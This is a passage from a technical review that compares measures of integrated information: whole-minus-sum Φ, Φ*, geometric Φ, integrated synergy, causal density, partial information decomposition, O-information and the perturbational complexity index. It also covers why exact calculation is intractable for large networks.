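This measure is the increase in uncertainty about the past when each part's past is inferred only from that part's own present state. It equals the whole-minus-sum value plus the total correlation between the parts at a single moment, which keeps it from going negative. But it can exceed the total information. In another of Tegmark's examples, two bits start at 00 and move to either 00 or 11 with equal probability. The starting state is certain, so the total information is 0, yet his version of the measure gives 1 bit, all of it from the single random choice that sets both bits.

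Decoder-based Φ* treats the calculation as a problem of decoding. Someone who knows the present state and the system's true transition probabilities can extract I(X₀; X₁) bits about the past. Oizumi and colleagues replace the true probabilities with the product of each part's own,

q(X₁ | X₀) = Πₖ p(M₁ᵏ | M₀ᵏ)

and calculate how many bits a decoder can still extract with these wrong probabilities. This smaller amount is I*, and

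Φ* = I(X₀; X₁) − I*(X₀; X₁)

Finding I* involves raising the wrong probabilities to a power β and choosing the β that gives the decoder the most information. A β below 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly, which helps when the parts' own predictions are too confident. I* always lies between zero and the total information, so Φ* meets both requirements. Mediano and colleagues found that the original Gaussian formula for Φ* was wrong and derived a new one, although their results matched the original simulations.

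Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the distance between the real system and the closest model in which no part influences another:

Φ_G = min D[p(X₀, X₁) ‖ q(X₀, X₁)]

Φ_G is the distance from the full model to the closest model q in which each part's next state depends only on that part's present state. These models have no connections between parts, but the parts may share noise. Stochastic interaction is the distance to the closest model with neither connections between parts nor shared noise, so it is never smaller than Φ_G for the same partition.

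Integrated synergy, ψ, subtracts everything that the parts can provide separately:

ψ = I(X₀; X₁) − I∪(M₀¹, M₀², …; X₁)

I∪ is the information that the parts carry about the whole system's next state, with any information they share counted only once. Calculating it requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues take I∪ to be the information carried by the most informative part. With two parts, ψ is then the information that the less informative part adds once the other is known.

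Causal density averages the flow of information from one part to another over all r(r − 1) ordered pairs of parts:

CD = (1/(r(r − 1))) Σ I(M₀ⁱ; M₁ʲ | all other parts at time 0)

Each term in causal density measures how much the present state of part i improves the prediction of part j's next state when the present states of all the other parts, including j, are already known. Causal density does not use a minimum information partition. It is zero when the parts are independent and also when they are so tightly synchronized that no part adds predictive information to the rest.

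| Measure | Can it be negative? | Can it exceed the total information? | Calculation for Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Yes | No | Direct formula |
| Stochastic interaction Φ̃ | No | Yes | Direct formula |
| Decoder-based Φ* | No | No | Search over one number, β |
| Geometric Φ_G | No | No | Numerical minimisation over many numbers |
| Integrated synergy ψ | No | No | Direct formula, given a definition of redundancy |
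| Causal density | No | No | Direct formula |

For continuous signals that are not Gaussian, only whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction and causal density have a general method of estimation.

The preprint by Mediano and colleagues also lists stochastic interaction as the only measure that changes with the units of measurement, because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on those units. This seems to be a mistake, since rescaling a signal shifts the parts' total entropy and the whole's entropy by the same amount, and the shifts cancel. The scale matters only if researchers normalise by entropy when they choose the partition.

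### Two coupled units

Mediano and colleagues compared all six measures on linear networks with Gaussian noise, always across divisions into equal halves and without normalisation.

In the smallest network, each of two units takes as its next value a times the sum of both present values, plus noise. The noise in the two units has correlation c, as if part of it came from a common source. The coupling a must stay below 0.5, or the activity grows without limit. For a = 0.4, the formulas give these values in bits:

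| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.12 | −0.29 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction Φ̃ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Decoder-based Φ* | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Geometric Φ_G | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Integrated synergy ψ | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Whole-minus-sum Φ turns negative once the noise correlation c reaches about 0.15. As c approaches 1, the two units become identical, so each predicts its own next value as well as the pair does, and the formula subtracts the same information twice.

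Stochastic interaction instead grows without limit as c approaches 1. At c = 0.9 it is 1.24 bits, well above the total information. Two unconnected units with the same noise correlation would give 1.20 bits, so the coupling contributes almost nothing to this value.

Φ_G, like the total information, depends only on the coupling. Φ*, ψ and causal density all rise with stronger coupling and fall as the units' noise becomes more correlated. Mediano and colleagues consider this the right behaviour for a measure of both integration and segregation, since shared noise makes the units less distinct. Between c = 0 and c = 0.5, Φ* loses about three quarters of its value, ψ a little over half and causal density about a third.

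### Eight units

They next used an eight-unit network that Barrett and Seth had optimised for high whole-minus-sum Φ. This measure no longer became negative. Φ* and causal density still fell with noise correlation, but less steeply, and ψ rose slightly instead of falling. The two-unit results therefore do not carry over reliably, even to eight units.

To test the effect of wiring, they compared six networks of eight units with uncorrelated noise. They scaled each network so that the largest eigenvalue of its connection matrix had a magnitude of 0.9. Two came from Barrett and Seth's search for high Φ, one with equal connection weights and one with varying weights. The small-world network was a two-way ring with two long-range connections added.

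| Measure | Order of the six networks, highest first |
|---|---|
| Total information, Φ_G, ψ | One-way ring, weighted, two-way ring, small-world, equal-weight, fully connected |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ* | One-way ring, weighted, equal-weight, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Φ̃, causal density | Weighted, one-way ring, equal-weight, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |
| Small-world index | Weighted, small-world, equal-weight, fully connected, two-way ring, one-way ring |

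"Weighted" and "equal-weight" are the two networks optimised for Φ. Mediano and colleagues write that stochastic interaction was the only measure that did not rank the one-way ring first, but in their ranking causal density did not either. Every measure ranked the fully connected network last, which they attribute to the strong correlations between its units.

Much of the ring's high score comes from the scaling. A one-way ring passes each signal on at 0.9 of its strength without mixing it with any other, so eight independent signals persist from step to step. The fully connected network has only one persistent pattern, in which all the units rise and fall together, and everything else dies out almost at once. The total information is about 9.6 bits in the one-way ring, 3.9 in the two-way ring and 1.3 in the fully connected network. On this test, Φ_G and ψ rank the six networks in the same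 order as the total information does.

The networks' ranking also depends on how strong the connections are. When Mediano and colleagues scaled the largest eigenvalue to 0.5, as Barrett and Seth had done, the two optimised networks replaced the ring as the highest scorers on whole-minus-sum Φ.

The small-world index from network theory, which compares a network's clustering and path lengths with those of random networks, ranks the six networks quite differently and puts the one-way ring last. Mediano and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.4 between this index and total information, Φ_G, Φ* and ψ, and conclude, counterintuitively, that more complex networks integrate less information. The rankings in their preprint give weaker correlations of −0.2 for three of these quantities and about zero for Φ*. With only six networks, even −0.4 could easily arise by chance. The rankings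 do show that none of the measures tracks small-world structure.

### Random networks

The last test used random networks of varying density and noise correlation, with 50 networks for each combination and the same scaling to 0.9. All the measures of integrated information except Φ_G were highest at an intermediate density. Adding connections at first increases the interaction between units, but beyond some point it weakens every connection, because the scaling fixes the overall strength.

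On these networks Φ* rose with noise correlation, although it had fallen in the two smaller tests. Whole-minus-sum Φ, ψ and causal density fell.

Mediano and colleagues then plotted each measure against the average correlation between units, expecting a good measure of complexity to peak at intermediate correlation. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density peaked there. Stochastic interaction had a small peak but mostly rose with correlation, and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell.

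They conclude that ψ, Φ* and causal density are the most promising of the six measures. They call whole-minus-sum Φ erratic, and more so when the search includes divisions into unequal parts. The recommendation holds for small, linear, Gaussian networks, and for ψ it depends on the definition of redundancy they chose. They also warn against treating any of these measures as an approximation of the causal Φ.

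### Tegmark's taxonomy

Simulations are one way to choose among the measures. Tegmark instead listed the ways in which anyone could build one and excluded those with undesirable properties. His starting point is that every such measure compares how the system really evolves with how it would evolve if two parts did not affect each other. Building a measure then takes four choices:

- how to approximate the separate evolution of the parts (five options, such as replacing the other part with noise or finding the best-fitting separate model)
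- which probabilities to compare: those of both moments together, of the next state, or of one part's next or previous state (four options)
- whether the present state is fully known, known only as a separate distribution for each part, or unknown (three options)
- how to measure the distance between two distributions (seven options)

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 combinations. Most are zero, undefined or identical to others, and with relative entropy as the distance, 21 remain.

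Some of these measures fail because they are not zero for two parts that never interact. For example, the mutual information between the parts' complete histories is positive if the parts merely started out correlated. Whole-minus-sum Φ fails because it can be negative. A measure that fits the separate model to the known present state is zero for every deterministic system, so it detects only correlated noise. Several others are always close to zero because they measure the error of a particular approximation, not how strongly the parts interact.

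The choice of distance mainly affects computing time. The earth mover's distance, which version 3.0 uses, takes time that grows faster than the square of the number of states, and the number of states doubles with every added on-off unit. Tegmark shortlists version 3.0 only for very small systems. He also proposes a hybrid that keeps the relative entropy of the 2008 measure and takes the smaller of a cause value and an effect value. Like version 3.0, this hybrid is zero when influence runs only one way.

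His final list of seven measures includes Φ* and what he calls the Markov measure, which equals stochastic interaction for stationary data. Φ* and the Markov measure gave similar values on 3,000 randomly generated distributions, but they differ when shared noise dominates. For example, with two bits that always agree and take a new random value at every step, Φ* is 0 and the Markov measure is 1 bit.

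These authors disagree mainly about whether that 1 bit should count. Tegmark finds it debatable, since no information passes between the bits but shared information flowing into both links them. Oizumi and colleagues reject the measure because a system that carries no information from one moment to the next should have none to integrate. Their objection seems stronger for brain recordings, where a common input or a measurement artefact can produce the same effect. Φ* passes all three assessments, though its rise with noise correlation in random networks remains unexplained.

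### Measures compared on brain recordings

Recent studies have compared a few of these measures on real brains. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to scan 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice, awake and under various anaesthetics. They calculated whole-minus-sum Φ, corrected for redundancy, for every pair of brain regions and averaged the results.

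The revised measure fell under every anaesthetic in every species, except for a combination of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice. It rose again when people recovered, and when researchers woke anaesthetised macaques by stimulating the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The uncorrected Φ gave inconsistent results and was sometimes negative, as expected from the two-unit network when regions' activity is strongly correlated. However, an average over pairs does not identify the weakest division, so it could still be high for a brain split into two separate halves.

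In macaques, Φ* distinguished conscious from unconscious states better than entropy or mutual information did, and only Φ* followed the fine changes caused by thalamic stimulation. Afrasiabi and colleagues (2021) found this by recording from inside the brain during waking, sleep, anaesthesia and stimulation, according to a July 2026 review, *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*.

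Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, found that Φ in small cortical circuits is lower in non-REM sleep than in waking. The drop was largest in brief periods when the neurons fell silent together. Silence lowers almost any measure of information, so this result supports the general prediction but does not favour one formula over another.

### The perturbational complexity index

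Clinicians use a different quantity, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), to assess whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. The analysis turns the response into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each location on the cortex and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the activity at that location and moment clearly exceeds its level before the pulse.

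A compression algorithm, Lempel–Ziv, then counts how many different patterns it needs to reproduce the table. It reads through a sequence and starts a new piece whenever it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. The sequence 0101010101010101 breaks into three pieces, because after the first two digits everything repeats. The sequence 0001101001000101, also 16 digits long, breaks into six. If the table has L entries and c pieces, and H is the entropy of a single entry given the share of ones, then

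PCI = c log₂ L / (L H)

A random table with the same share of ones would score about 1. A 2019 variant analyses transitions between states of the response instead of compressing it, and is much faster to compute.

Like Φ, PCI relies on intervention and requires integration and differentiation together. If the pulse activates only the tissue beneath the coil, the response is local and contains few patterns. If it sets off the same wave everywhere, as in deep sleep, the table is large but compresses well. Only activity that the pulse causes enters the table, so varied signals from unconnected sources do not raise the score, whereas they would raise a score computed from a spontaneous recording.

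The 2026 review goes too far in calling PCI a direct operationalisation of integrated information theory. Calculating PCI does not involve partitioning the system, comparing the whole with its parts or using transition probabilities. Experimenters perturb one place at a time instead of setting the system to each of its states. A high PCI is therefore compatible with many values of Φ, and a successful test of PCI does not show that any particular formula for Φ is right.

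In 2016 Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues calibrated the index on 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, in states ranging from wakefulness to sleep and anaesthesia. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious states without error. They chose the cutoff using those same people, so the results from new patients are more informative. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cutoff. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who were awake but showed no such signs. These nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, but no behavioural test could confirm this.

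## How can redundancy be told apart from synergy?

Whole-minus-sum Φ can be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of integration. Suppose two units always have the same value, 0 or 1 equally often. At each step, both flip with probability 0.11 and otherwise both stay the same. The entropy of this random flip is almost exactly 0.5 bits, so the pair's present state removes 0.5 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. Each unit alone gives just as much information about its own next state, because the two always match. The formula therefore gives Φ = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 bits.

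The whole contains this half bit once, but the formula subtracts it twice. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading whole-minus-sum Φ as "net synergy", or synergy minus redundancy. A positive value then means that the whole predicts its future better than the parts do separately. A negative value does not rule out synergy, because redundancy may outweigh it.

### Partial information decomposition

To separate the two, Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that several sources carry about one target. With sources A and B and a target T, there are four components. Redundant information (Red) is available from A alone and also from B alone. Each source may also have unique information (Un), which the other lacks. Synergistic information (Syn) is available only from A and B together. The components have to add up to the ordinary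 mutual information:

I(A; T) = Red + Un(A)

I(B; T) = Red + Un(B)

I(A, B; T) = Red + Un(A) + Un(B) + Syn

If T is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, neither coin alone gives any information about T, but together they give 1 bit, which Williams and Beer count as synergy. If two variables are both copies of T, the whole bit is redundant.

The three equations have four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives Syn − Red, so the mutual information determines the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either. Suppose T is 1 only when both coins are 1. Each coin then provides 0.31 bits about T, and the two together provide 0.81 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits. Redundancy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 bits, and synergy correspondingly from 0.19 to 0.50 bits, without any component being negative. Defining one component separately,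 usually redundancy, determines the other three.

### Competing definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer measure redundancy by finding the least information that either source provides about each outcome of the target, then averaging these minimums over all outcomes. A simpler rule, common for Gaussian signals, is to take the smaller of I(A; T) and I(B; T).

When A and B are independent fair coins and the target is the pair (A, B), both rules report 1 bit of redundancy because each coin provides 1 bit about the target. Yet A reveals only the first half of the target and B only the second. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) therefore argues that the original measure does not fully capture redundancy. The identity property fixes this by requiring two sources' redundancy about the pair they form to equal the mutual information between them, which is zero for independent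 coins.

The table compares three definitions. The BROJA measure, named after its authors' initials, satisfies the identity property. The shared-exclusions measure defines redundancy as what two observers both know if each sees only one source.

| Definition | Target is the pair (A, B): redundancy | Target is the pair (A, B): synergy | Target is A-xor-B: redundancy | Target is A-xor-B: synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
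| Williams and Beer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| BROJA | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 bits | 0.415 bits | −0.585 bits | 0.415 bits |

To see why the redundancy is negative, suppose both coins show 0, so their exclusive-or is 0. Two observers each see a different coin, so both know that at least one coin shows 0. This leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of which gives an exclusive-or of 0. Their shared knowledge is misinformation because it lowers the probability of the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3.

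### Requirements that conflict

*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no definition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property, all reasonable requirements, without allowing negative components. The counterexample is the exclusive-or network of three units, with all three units as sources and their joint state as the target. Each unit provides 1 bit about the target, which has only 2 bits of entropy, so some units must share information. But any two units are independent and together determine the whole target, so the identity property implies that no two share information. The conflict needs at least three sources, because the BROJA measure meets all the requirements with two.

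The identity property is itself open to dispute, so a researcher could simply drop it. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove a conflict that does not depend on it. They use three properties of ordinary mutual information:

- It is never negative.
- It does not change if the outcomes are relabelled.
- It obeys a chain rule, so the information about a two-part target is the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known.

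Let the sources A and B be independent fair coins, let C be their exclusive-or, and let the target consist of A and C. Suppose we calculate the redundancy by adding up the information the sources share about each part of the target, given any part already counted. If we start with A, the redundancy is 0, because B gives no information about A and, once A is known, the source A adds nothing about C. If we start with C, neither coin alone gives any information about it, but once C is known, either coin reveals A, so they share 1 bit. The redundancy is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on the order.

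Any two of the three properties can hold together, but not all three. This conflict is the basis for the objection that partial information decomposition is not a proper extension of information theory. Allowing negative components does not resolve it. A definition that keeps the chain rule and ignores the order of the parts must still violate one of two basic expectations. The first is that a source with no information about the target shares none, and the second is that two sources which each determine the target share all the information about it. The shared-exclusions measure violates the first.

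Matthias and colleagues say that abandoning the method would be understandable but premature. They point out that researchers can give up the chain rule if a measure otherwise has a convincing interpretation, and that artificial neurons have learned successfully using rules built on these components. Their counterexamples also use discrete variables, so a definition restricted to continuous signals might avoid the conflict.

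The objection seems to rule out treating "0.4 bits of synergy" as a fact of the same standing as 0.4 bits of mutual information. The difference between synergy and redundancy is unaffected, because it follows from mutual information alone. Any reported amount of synergy should therefore come with the name of the redundancy function used to calculate it, and a result is more convincing if it holds under several functions.

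### Sixteen components over time

Partial information decomposition has only one target, but a network has several units in both its present and next states. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) therefore decomposes the time-delayed mutual information across both states. For two units, A and B, information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic now, and any of the same four at the next step, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 components. Information that is unique to A now and unique to B next has moved from A to B. Information that is unique to A now and redundant next has been copied to B.

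Nine of the sixteen equations come from the mutual information between A, B or the pair now and A, B or the pair at the next step. Six more come from partial information decompositions, three forwards in time and three backwards. The last requires a definition of double redundancy, the information that both units hold now and both hold at the next step. One option is the smallest of the four mutual informations between a single unit now and a single unit at the next step.

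Whole-minus-sum Φ can then be written in terms of the sixteen components. It adds nine of them:

- the four in which information is synergistic now, whatever form it takes next
- the three in which redundant or unique information becomes synergistic
- the two in which unique information moves from one unit to the other

Six components cancel, such as information that stays in one unit. Double redundancy is counted once in the whole and once in each of the two parts, so the formula subtracts it once overall. The value is therefore negative for the two units that flip together, because their half bit is entirely double redundancy.

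Mediano, Rosas and colleagues correct Φ by adding double redundancy back:

Φ_R = Φ + double redundancy

For the two identical units, Φ_R = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 bits, which is reasonable because the second unit only repeats the first. For the two Gaussian units with a coupling of 0.4, Φ falls from 0.12 to −0.65 bits as the noise correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. With the minimum rule, Φ_R falls only from 0.43 to 0.05 bits over the same range, approaching zero as the units become copies of each other.

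They also tested the correction on a simulated human brain of 83 regions. As they strengthened the coupling between regions, firing rates rose sharply at a certain point. Average Φ over all pairs of regions dropped there, often below zero, while Φ_R peaked. Earlier studies had found that the model fits recordings of awake people best at about this coupling. The correction can therefore reverse a conclusion, but the peak supports Φ_R only if integration really is highest at that point.

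### What the older measures combine

Φ_R still adds together different effects. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues give three systems of two on-off units, A and B, that all have a Φ of 1 bit. In the first, B copies A's previous value while A is random, so unique information moves from A to B. In the second, A takes the exclusive-or of both previous values while B is random, so synergistic information becomes unique to A. In the third, the next state is random except that whether the number of "on" units is even or odd never changes, so the information is synergistic both before and after. None has any double redundancy, so Φ_R is also 1 bit for each.

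They then asked how four measures respond to a system with only one of the sixteen components. A plus means that the measure is positive, and a minus that it is negative:

| Now → next | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Geometric Φ_G | Integrated synergy ψ | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic → synergistic | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Synergistic → unique or redundant | + | + | + | + |
| Unique or redundant → synergistic | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
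| Unique to one unit → unique to the other | + | + | 0 | + |
| Unique → redundant | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| Unique → unique to the same unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant → unique | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant → redundant | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Geometric Φ_G and causal density respond to the same components, but whole-minus-sum Φ and ψ differ from them and from each other. Some of the measures' disagreement on the same network therefore comes from their definitions and would remain with perfect data. The system that preserves parity has a causal density of zero because each unit's next value, taken alone, is random. Any method that predicts one unit at a time would miss the 1 bit of information in the parity.

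The components depend on the choice of redundancy function as much as those of partial information decomposition do. For the two units that swap values at every step, the 2 bits consist of 1 bit moving each way if the function treats independent coins as sharing no information about the pair they form. Under the minimum rule, the coins share 1 bit. When the sixteen equations are solved, the components then include 2 bits that stay synergistic and four values of −1 bit each. Φ_R is 2 bits in both cases because double redundancy is zero. Double redundancy is the only component needed to calculate Φ_R, which makes it less sensitive to the choice of function than the full list of sixteen.

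### O-information

The O-information avoids choosing a redundancy function by measuring only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, define it as

Ω = TC − DTC

TC is the total correlation. DTC, the dual total correlation, is the entropy that the units share, which Tononi, Edelman and Sporns used in 1998 as a shortcut for neural complexity. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates.

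| Network | TC | DTC | Ω | C_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical units | 2 | 1 | +1 bit | 1 bit |
| A, B, A-xor-B | 1 | 2 | −1 bit | 1 bit |
| A, B, A-xor-B, copy of A | 2 | 2 | 0 bits | 1.83 bits |
| Two identical pairs | 2 | 2 | 0 bits | 1.67 bits |

The first two rows show that neural complexity can't tell copies from parity, and this is true at any size. For three units, C_N is the average mutual information between one unit and the other two, which equals (TC + DTC)/3. The sum is 3 bits in both networks, so C_N is 1 bit in both, while TC − DTC has opposite signs. *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020) describes the sum, called S-information, as an account of dependence at all orders. The sum therefore can't separate redundancy from synergy.

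Ω is always zero when units have only pairwise dependence, as in the two identical pairs, but it can also be zero because redundancy and synergy cancel. In the third network, the redundancy added by the copy of A exactly offsets the synergy of the exclusive-or. Ω also describes the units at a single moment, so unlike integrated information decomposition, it does not show how information moves between them.

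### Two meanings of integration

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the word "integration" covers two different things. Units can be integrated because they duplicate one another, or because they jointly provide information that none provides alone. The three identical units are integrated in the first sense and the exclusive-or network in the second.

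Redundancy and synergy respond differently to damage. If one of the three identical units fails, the other two still agree and carry the bit, but if any unit of the exclusive-or network fails, the remaining two are independent. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a trade-off between the robustness of redundancy and the efficiency of synergy. They cite evidence that redundancy dominates in the brain's primary sensory and motor areas, while synergy is concentrated in networks linked to higher cognition. Researchers have since looked for a similar division inside language models.

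"Differentiation" is ambiguous too, since units can differ because they are unrelated or because they play complementary roles. In the exclusive-or network, only measuring all three units together shows that their roles are complementary.

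## Why is exact calculation out of reach for large networks, and what do approximations recover?

Each added unit roughly doubles the number of joint states a network can have, the number of groups of units inside it, and the number of ways to divide it in two. Calculating the causal versions of Φ requires nested searches through several of these sets, so exact values are limited to networks of about a dozen units. For measures estimated from recordings, good search methods can find the division across which a system is least integrated, even with 50 or more signals. No method has yet done this for causal Φ in systems of that size.

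### Counting states, groups and divisions

A system of n on-off units has 2ⁿ joint states. Calculating C_N from its definition requires the entropy of every non-empty group of units, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups. There are also 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide the system in two, since each unit can go on either side, swapping the sides changes nothing, and neither side can be empty.

The table gives these counts for ten units, for twenty, and for the 272 attention heads of a language model with 34 layers of eight heads each. Attention heads combine information from different words. Their outputs are continuous, so the first two rows give the model's counts as if each head were either on or off.

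| Quantity | 10 units | 20 units | 272 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint states | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 7.6 × 10⁸¹ |
| Entries in the transition table, stored unit by unit | 10,240 | 20,971,520 | 2.1 × 10⁸⁴ |
| Groups of units | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 7.6 × 10⁸¹ |
| Divisions into two parts | 511 | 524,287 | 3.8 × 10⁸¹ |
| Pairs of units | 45 | 190 | 36,856 |

Testing all of the roughly half a million two-way divisions of 20 signals is manageable if each test is quick. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, timed this exhaustive search on simulated Gaussian signals. Their fitted curve for stochastic interaction gives about three minutes for 20 signals, a day and a half for 30 and almost three years for 40. Geometric Φ_G takes longer because it needs a numerical minimisation for every division,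 and its fitted curve gives an hour and a half for 20 signals and three months for 30.

### Searches inside searches

Version 3.0 requires far more computation per system. A mechanism of m units and a purview of p units can be divided together in 2ᵐ⁺ᵖ⁻¹ − 1 ways, and each division requires a comparison. The three logic gates in the standard example need 289 comparisons for causes and 289 for effects, summed over all mechanisms and purviews. The algorithm repeats these after each of the six one-way cuts, for a total of 4,046. A system of ten units needs about 3.5 billion comparisons before any cut and 3.6 trillion with all 1,022 cuts. These counts are for one set of units in one state, and finding the complex means repeating the calculation for every subset.

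Each comparison also takes longer as purviews grow. Mayner and colleagues give the time needed to compute the earth mover's distance as proportional to n·2³ⁿ for a purview of n units, or about ten billion steps for ten units. They avoid this calculation for effects, but not for causes, because the units' next states are independent once the present state is fixed, so the distance is the sum of the distances for single units.

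"PyPhi: A toolbox for integrated information theory" gives the software's worst-case running time as on the order of n × 53ⁿ for n units, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ for ten units and 6 × 10³⁵ for twenty. It gives a practical limit of about 10 to 12 units. The paper also reports timings for noisy majority gates arranged in a ring, with connections running both ways between neighbours. On 32 processor cores, finding the main complex took about 1 second for three gates, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. Going from five gates to seven multiplied the time by about 600, and at that rate nine gates would take ten weeks. The limit of 10 to 12 units therefore seems to apply only to networks in which PyPhi can skip much of the work, for example because many connections are missing.

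Version 4.0 needs less computation to test each cut, because it compares the probabilities of a single state instead of rebuilding every concept. But it has many more cuts to test, including cuts into more than two parts. *System Integrated Information* explains that these can't be skipped, because a cut that severs more connections can still have the lowest loss per connection.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a total of 150 cuts for four units. The same counting rule gives about 40 million for ten units and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) gives the search time as on the order of n factorial, which is similar in size (20 factorial is 2.4 × 10¹⁸).

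### The data needed to estimate probabilities

Exact calculation requires the network's transition probabilities, so a faster computer would not help if they are unknown. Suppose a recording yields one joint state every 10 milliseconds, and a researcher wants 100 visits to each state, enough to estimate each unit's probability of being on next to within about five percentage points. Ten on-off units need at least 17 minutes of recording, and twenty need at least 12 days. Real activity visits some states often and others rarely or never, so the true requirement is longer and may be impossible to meet.

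Onoda could calculate the version 4.0 Φ from sleep recordings because each calculation covered only a small local circuit. Even for a small circuit, the transition probability table estimated from a recording has to meet the theory's assumptions. Mayner and colleagues warn that such a table may lack the Markov property or conditional independence, and they advise checking both before using PyPhi.

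### An average can be sampled, but a minimum can't

C_N and Φ both involve exponentially many groups or divisions, but C_N averages over its groups. A researcher can estimate that average from a random sample of groups, as an opinion poll estimates a national average. The error depends on the number of groups sampled and how much their values vary, and hardly at all on how many groups exist.

The fifty separate pairs of identical units have a C_N of 842 bits. Calculating C_N from its definition for an arbitrary system of 100 units would require computing about 10³⁰ entropies. If we instead draw 100 random groups of each size from 1 to 99, or 9,900 groups in all, and average their mutual information with the rest of the system, the estimate for the fifty pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 bits, or less than 0.2%.

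Sampling doesn't work for finding a minimum, because the lowest value may occur at a single division. If 100 units form two unconnected halves of 50, with strong connections inside each half, exactly one of the roughly 6 × 10²⁹ divisions into two parts has zero loss. A random sample would almost certainly miss it. The lowest sampled loss is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and in this case it could be far above zero.

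Sampling reduces the number of groups but not their size. A typical group in a 100-unit system has 50 units, so estimating its entropy directly requires the frequencies of 2⁵⁰ joint states if the units are binary. Studies that sample groups therefore usually assume Gaussian signals as well, or use only small groups.

### Is the difficulty proven?

The figures for PyPhi and version 4.0 apply to particular algorithms and don't rule out faster ones. PyPhi's running time is polynomial in the length of its input, a transition table with 2ⁿ rows, since 53ⁿ is roughly the number of rows raised to the power 5.7. The time grows exponentially with n because the table does.

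But a network can have a much shorter description, such as a list of its gates, and then one part of the calculation, finding a previous state that leads to a given state, can be hard. Suppose each unit switches on if at least one of three conditions held a step earlier, each condition being that a particular unit was on or that it was off. A previous state that leads to all units being on must meet at least one of the three conditions for every unit. Finding such a state is the satisfiability problem with three conditions per clause (3-SAT), which is NP-complete. No fast algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

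Under the 2008 definition of integrated information, the effective information of the present state is n − log₂ k bits for a deterministic network of n binary elements, where k is the number of previous states that lead to the present one. The same k determines the cause side of intrinsic information in version 4.0 of the theory. Any method that always calculated these quantities correctly from a list of the network's gates, and reported when k is zero, would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem.

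This argument covers only what the whole system specifies about its past, so it doesn't show that Φ across the weakest cut is equally hard to compute. The effect side might determine that value without the count. In the search over cuts, an algorithm that can only evaluate the loss one cut at a time has to test every cut if the losses could be any numbers, because the last untested cut might have the lowest loss. A faster search is possible only if the losses follow some pattern that rules this out.

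### Gaussian formulas

Gaussian signals remove the sum over joint states. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* lists formulas for most of Tegmark's candidate measures that need only the covariance matrix and the covariances between one moment and the next. For stochastic interaction across a cut into parts A and B, the formula is

Φ̃ = ½ log₂ [(det Σ_A × det Σ_B) / det Σ]

Σ is the covariance of the errors when the whole present state predicts the whole next state. Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariances of the errors when each part's present state alone predicts its own next state. In the two-unit network with a coupling of 0.4 and independent noise, the error variance for each unit is 1 when predicting from both units and 1.235 when predicting from that unit alone. The formula gives ½ log₂(1.235²), or 0.30 bits.

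The number of arithmetic steps needed to compute a determinant grows with the cube of the number of signals, so doubling the signals multiplies the steps by about eight. For 272 signals it takes about 20 million steps, which a modern processor completes in a fraction of a second. The amount of data needed falls just as sharply. Twenty signals require estimating 610 numbers (210 covariances at one moment and 400 across time), and 272 signals require 111,112.

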